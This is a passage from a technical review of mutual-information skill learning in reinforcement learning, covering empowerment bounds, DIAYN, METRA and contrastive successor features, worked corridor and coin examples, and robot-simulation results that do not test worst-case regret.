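Even with these bounds, higher information doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. An agent that always reaches five of ten rooms, and can't reach the rest, succeeds on half of all goals. So does an agent that reaches each of the ten rooms half the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other nine at random. The observed room can carry 1.61 nats about the first agent's goal, but only 0.51 about the second's. If the second agent's success rate rises to 0.6, it reaches goals more often than the first on average, but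 its information rises only to 0.75 nats. An agent with 1.61 nats can have any average success rate from 0.5 to about 0.86.

In deterministic environments, the exact-time criterion removes this ambiguity. Let $N$ be the number of states and $J^*$ the best average success over uniformly chosen goals. Then $K$-step empowerment is exactly $\ln(NJ^*)$, because $NJ^*$ is the number of states the agent can reach in $K$ steps, so empowerment and $J^*$ rank every pair of states identically. If the agent instead receives independent random rewards on the final state, its average attainable utility also rises with the number of reachable states. The reversal between A and B therefore requires noise.

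Applying these results to MISL takes one more step, because a pre-trained agent has to assign a skill to each goal. Training usually selects skills uniformly, but the agent may assign some skills to many more goals than others. Modirshanechi and colleagues bound the resulting gap between the training objective and the information about goals. The gap is zero if every skill is assigned to the same number of goals, but the bound grows quickly as the assignment becomes less even. With ten possible observed states, a total variation distance of 0.1 between the two skill distributions allows a gap of up to 1.0 nat, while the maximum possible information is 2.3 nats.

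The analysis assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and skills, that each goal specifies a complete state, and that the assignment of goals to skills is fixed. Its main results also assume uniformly distributed goals, though an appendix extends them to other distributions. For reaching a goal within a deadline, the general result holds in only one direction, and the best training objective is still an open question.

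Modirshanechi and colleagues also show that a set of skills can have maximal mutual information with the whole trajectory yet give the agent no choice about where to be at step $K$. This happens when the skills follow completely different paths to the same final state. Turner and colleagues suggest fixing empowerment by observing the whole trajectory, but that would reward such skills.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) relates effective empowerment to average reward when an AI assistant tries to help a person whose goals it doesn't know. The theorem assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, and that their reward function is uniformly distributed over a scaled simplex. For a discount factor close enough to 1, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward.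 Because this too is only a lower bound, an assistant that increases the person's empowerment may still reduce their reward, as the robot can in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

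## How closely trained skill learners follow the theory

The theorems about MISL describe skills that exactly maximize mutual information. One can compute such skills directly in a small environment. A simulated robot has too many states for that, so practical methods train a neural network by trial and error, and the result may be far from optimal.

### One round of training

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a widely used MISL algorithm that Eysenbach, Gupta, Ibarz and Levine introduced in 2018. It repeats four steps, which Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, present in a form that covers most MISL methods:

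1. Draw a label $z$ from a fixed distribution.
2. Run the policy network with that label as an extra input, and store the states it visits.
3. Train a classifier $q(z\mid s)$ to guess the label from a stored state.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with $\ln q(z\mid s)$ as the reward.

The reward is highest in states where the classifier confidently guesses the right label. The classifier is necessary because the exact reward, $\ln p(z\mid s)$, depends on how often every skill visits $s$, and this changes whenever the policy does. Using an approximation gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

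$$I(s;z)\;\ge\;H(z)+\mathbb E\big[\ln q(z\mid s)\big],$$

where $H(z)$ is the entropy of the labels. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the classifier's, so it closes when the classifier is exact.

In the two-state environment, one label means "always toss" and the other "never toss", and both are equally likely. Heads can only come from "always toss", which also produces a third of the tails. With an exact classifier, the bound equals the mutual information, 0.216 nats. With a half-trained classifier that labels heads correctly but assigns the two labels equal probability after tails, the bound is only 0.173 nats.

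The stored states also come from earlier versions of the policy, so the classifier is always somewhat out of date. This loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the bound holds for any $q$.

### Getting stuck through lack of exploration

Never visiting part of the environment is a much bigger problem than a loose bound. Suppose DIAYN has two equally likely labels in the corridor, and early in training the policy stays in the middle under label 1 and goes left under label 2. The classifier has no training data from the right cell, so assume it gives each label probability 1/2 there.

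Under label 1, the policy earns −0.10 on average by staying in the middle, where the classifier gives that label a probability of 91%. Going right would earn −0.63, because the classifier's prediction is uncertain in the right cell. Under label 2, the policy earns −0.24 by going left and would earn −0.86 by going right. Since going right would lower the reward under either label, training stops at a mutual information of 0.53 nats. Moving label 1 to the right cell would raise it to 0.62 nats, the most that two equally likely labels can achieve.

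A little exploration would fix this. If random actions occasionally took the agent to the right cell under label 1, the classifier would learn to associate that cell with label 1, and going right would then earn more reward than staying. The objective favours the better skills here, but the agent needs data from the right cell to learn them.

### The cost of fixed label probabilities

DIAYN gives every label the same probability, but the theorem's guarantee requires particular probabilities. Ji and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, was meant to learn the label probabilities as well. Its developers found the joint optimization difficult and used uniform probabilities in practice.

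In the two-state environment, equal probabilities lower the mutual information by only 3%, to 0.216 nats, but raise the worst-case divergence by 29%, to 0.288. The example in Ji and colleagues' proof is more general. One skill always leads to the same outcome, while the other leads to a second outcome with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to the first. The best probability for the second skill is

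$$p^*=\frac{1}{\beta\,\big(1+e^{h(\beta)/\beta}\big)},$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $\beta$. Setting $\beta=1/2$ gives 0.4, as in the two-state environment. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $p^*$ approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37. Equal probabilities then cost about 6% of the mutual information and raise the worst-case divergence by about 36%.

A continuous label removes this loss. For example, if the label is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the policy can always toss when it is below 0.4 and never toss otherwise. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend continuous uniform labels and note that the strongest current methods already use them.

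A continuous label lets the policy represent the right probabilities, but training still has to find them. In this example, five equally likely labels would also be enough, with two assigned to "always toss" and three to "never toss". If training instead starts with four labels on "always toss" and one on "never toss", and the classifier is exact, the reward for each label is highest when its behaviour stays the same. The split therefore never changes, and the worst-case divergence stays at 0.51 nats. The same happens with a continuous label that starts with the wrong proportions. Real training is less exact and may drift away from a bad split, but DIAYN's reward doesn't push it towards a better one.

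### What a shared network can represent

The theorem also assumes that each skill can be any policy, but in practice all the skills share one network's weights. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that a limited network may leave holes in the reachable set or split it into separate regions. In an extreme case, a network that can represent only deterministic policies reduces the corridor's triangle of reachable distributions to five separate points.

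Such a network could still produce the average of the skills by drawing a label at the start of each run. It could not represent the equivalent label-free policy, and it would lack many of the intermediate behaviours that an agent might adapt to. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether real networks learn fewer distinct skills as a result, and how this affects the average.

### Why high mutual information is not enough

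Since training never reaches the exact optimum, it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens as the mutual information falls short. The worst-case cost of a starting point depends only on the average state distribution, so different sets of skills can be compared directly. For the corridor:

| Skills after training | Mutual information (nats) | Worst-case cost from their average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
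| Left, middle and right, optimal probabilities | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Left, middle and right, equal probabilities | 0.872 | 0.916 |
| Left and right, equal probabilities | 0.624 | 2.30 |
| Left and middle, equal probabilities | 0.526 | Unbounded |
| Every label runs the optimal average policy | 0 | 0.873 |

In the fourth row, training got stuck. The mutual information is only 16% below the third row's, but the average of the skills never visits the right cell. In the last row, the label has no effect on behaviour, so the skills would be useless to an agent that has to choose among them, but their average is as good a starting point as any.

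The coding identity gives a general answer. Let $q^*$ be the optimal average, and suppose that training achieves a mutual information of $C-\varepsilon$. No reachable distribution is further than $C$ from $q^*$, so the identity implies

$$D(\bar\rho\,\|\,q^*)\le\varepsilon.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this implies, by Pinsker's inequality and the triangle inequality, that the worst-case regret of running the average without adapting is at most $\sqrt{C/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The bound also holds for regularized regret, because an agent that can adapt can also choose not to.

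With unrestricted rewards, a skill learner can fall short of the maximum mutual information by an arbitrarily small amount and still have an unbounded worst case. If the coin in the two-state environment is so biased that "always toss" spends only 2% of its time in heads, the capacity is 0.0074 nats. An agent that never tosses, whatever its label, falls short of the maximum by only that amount, but its worst case is unbounded because it never visits heads. High mutual information alone therefore can't confirm the minimax guarantee.

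### Whether METRA needs a Wasserstein objective

Mutual information also doesn't measure how far apart the skills are. A robot could satisfy the objective with slightly different twitches, as long as the classifier can tell them apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine designed METRA (2024) to avoid this by replacing mutual information with a measure of dependence based on Wasserstein distance, which Yang and colleagues also use to separate skills.

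METRA learns a vector of features $\phi(s)$ for each state, and its labels are vectors too. The features of consecutive states should be at most one unit apart, and the policy's reward for each step is

$$\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z.$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the total change in features multiplied by $z$. A skill therefore gets a high total reward by moving far in its own direction, and little from small movements in place.

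Zheng and colleagues asked whether METRA's strong results depend on the Wasserstein objective. They show that METRA's implementation limits the squared distance between consecutive states' features only on average, whereas the Wasserstein argument requires a limit for every pair. They trained METRA for 20 million steps on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and examined 10,000 transitions. The mean squared distance was 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but individual values were spread around it.

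With this weaker limit, METRA's method for learning features is close to maximizing a known lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(s,s';z)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\Delta\phi\cdot z\big]-\mathbb E\Big[\ln\mathbb E_{z'}\,e^{\Delta\phi\cdot z'}\Big],\qquad \Delta\phi=\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

The first term rewards features that move in the direction of the label in use. The second penalizes features that would also match randomly drawn labels. For small steps, the logarithm in the second term is approximately $\|\Delta\phi\|^2/2d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so limiting the average squared distance has a similar effect. This approximation predicts a slope of 0.25 for $d=2$, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.231.

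The bound concerns pairs of consecutive states, while the theorem concerns single states. This difference is harmless because redefining the state to include the previous state extends the guarantee to rewards that depend on transitions.

METRA's policy reward departs more seriously from the theory. It keeps only the first term of the bound and drops the second, which penalizes large steps in feature space. Zheng and colleagues interpret the resulting reward as mutual information plus an exploration bonus. The best policy for this reward doesn't necessarily maximize mutual information, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply to it.

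To test their interpretation, they built a simpler method called contrastive successor features (CSF). It learns features directly from the mutual-information bound, with five times the usual weight on the second term, and keeps METRA's policy reward. On Ant, replacing METRA's feature objective with the mutual-information bound did not change how much ground the robot covered. But training CSF's policy on the full bound failed to discover skills.

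So METRA's features can be learned without a Wasserstein objective, but its policies seem to need something beyond mutual information. The ablation doesn't show whether the skills that maximize mutual information are themselves poor or whether training gets stuck before finding them, as it does in the corridor. The theorem would be relevant to what a better optimizer could achieve only if the second explanation is right.

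### Results on simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA, DIAYN and three other methods in six environments, using ten random seeds. The environments were Ant, a two-legged "half cheetah", a quadruped, a humanoid and two object-manipulation tasks. The robot's observations were images in four of them.

The first measure was coverage, which for the moving robots is the number of distinct positions visited. CSF matched the best earlier methods in four of the six environments. It did much better than METRA in one manipulation task, but worse with the quadruped.

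The worst case depends partly on coverage, because a starting point that never visits a reachable state is infinitely far from any behaviour that does. But coverage ignores how often the agent visits each state. A state that takes up one millionth of the agent's time counts as covered, even though a behaviour that stays there is 13.8 nats from the average.

The second measure was how long the robot stayed at a randomly chosen goal when it used a skill selected from the learned features without further training. CSF did better than METRA on Ant and somewhat worse on the quadruped, the humanoid and one manipulation task. This measure averages over goals and tests individual skills, to which the minimax guarantee doesn't apply.

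For the third measure, a second network learned to pick a new skill every 25 steps in 200-step episodes, while the skills stayed fixed. CSF and METRA again performed similarly, and CSF beat the other methods on every task.

Switching between skills in this way differs from the adaptation in the theorem. In the corridor, an agent that knows only go-left and go-right spends a tenth of its time in the middle, however it mixes them at the start. If it can switch at every step, it can move back and forth and spend 53% of its time there. Good results from such a controller show that the skills are useful building blocks, but they give little evidence about how good the average of the skills is as a starting point.

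The methods also have practical limits that the theory doesn't predict. CSF's performance depends heavily on the number of dimensions in its label, and METRA's depends on it less. Neither method was consistently stable in a game with five rooms joined by corridors, where the actions are discrete and the layout changes between episodes.

### What the learned features capture

In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for CSF's success. They prove that, under certain conditions, CSF's features match the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation. An agent that sees only camera images could then use a linear formula to recover quantities such as its position from the features.

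The theorem's conditions are demanding. The change in state at each step must have unit length, point roughly in the direction of the label, and be equally likely to point in any direction overall. The labels must span the whole space, and training must reach the global optimum. Reizinger and colleagues cite measurements by Zheng and colleagues as evidence for the directional conditions, but those measurements are of METRA's learned features on Ant, whereas the theorem requires the same pattern in the true states.

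They tested the prediction by fitting a linear map from the features to the simulator's true state. The fit was good for the half cheetah, Ant and the quadruped when the agent observed the state directly. When the quadruped agent saw only images, the features still fitted well, but changes between consecutive states fitted less well. Training Ant with a small fixed set of labels reduced both the fit and coverage.

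Recovering the state doesn't guarantee good skills, and it isn't always necessary for them. On Ant, the linear fit was poor when there were fewer features than dimensions in the true state, but the learned skills still transferred well to new tasks. Reizinger and colleagues measured transfer by the return of the best run among the sampled skills. This measure is similar to the average attainable return that Ji and colleagues bound, except that it uses the environment's own task rewards instead of random ones.

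They also prove that a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random can't be diverse, because it behaves the same way for every label. They use this to argue against methods that strongly reward random actions. The two-state environment shows that this argument applies to skills but not to starting points. Choosing at random between the coin and staying in tails gives zero mutual information, but the resulting state distribution is $(1/4,3/4)$, the equally weighted average of the two skills, so it has the same worst-case cost of 0.288 nats.

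### The missing test of worst-case regret

None of these studies measures worst-case regret, so none tests the theorem's guarantee. The robot experiments measure coverage, average performance or how well features match the state. The tabular experiments are closer to the theorem. Eysenbach and colleagues plot where the skills lie in three-state environments with randomly chosen dynamics, which checks the geometry. Ji and colleagues calculate empowerment and average return in small environments, but they compute the skills directly, so their results don't show what DIAYN or CSF would learn.

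One could directly test how closely a skill learner follows the theory by training it in a gridworld, recording the average state distribution of its skills, and calculating the divergence of every vertex from that average. The largest divergence is the worst case, and the gap between it and the capacity is due to imperfect training. If a grid has too many vertices to list, Ji and colleagues' method of solving for random rewards would find a sample of them, but the true worst case could be higher than the largest divergence in the sample. Repeating the calculation for a policy trained to visit all states evenly would show whether skill learning gives a better starting point in practice.

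Even a good result would only partly test the theorem's relevance, because it would still measure adaptation in nats. A full test would also require starting an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from each of these policies, training it on the theory's worst-case rewards, and counting the steps it needs to learn them.
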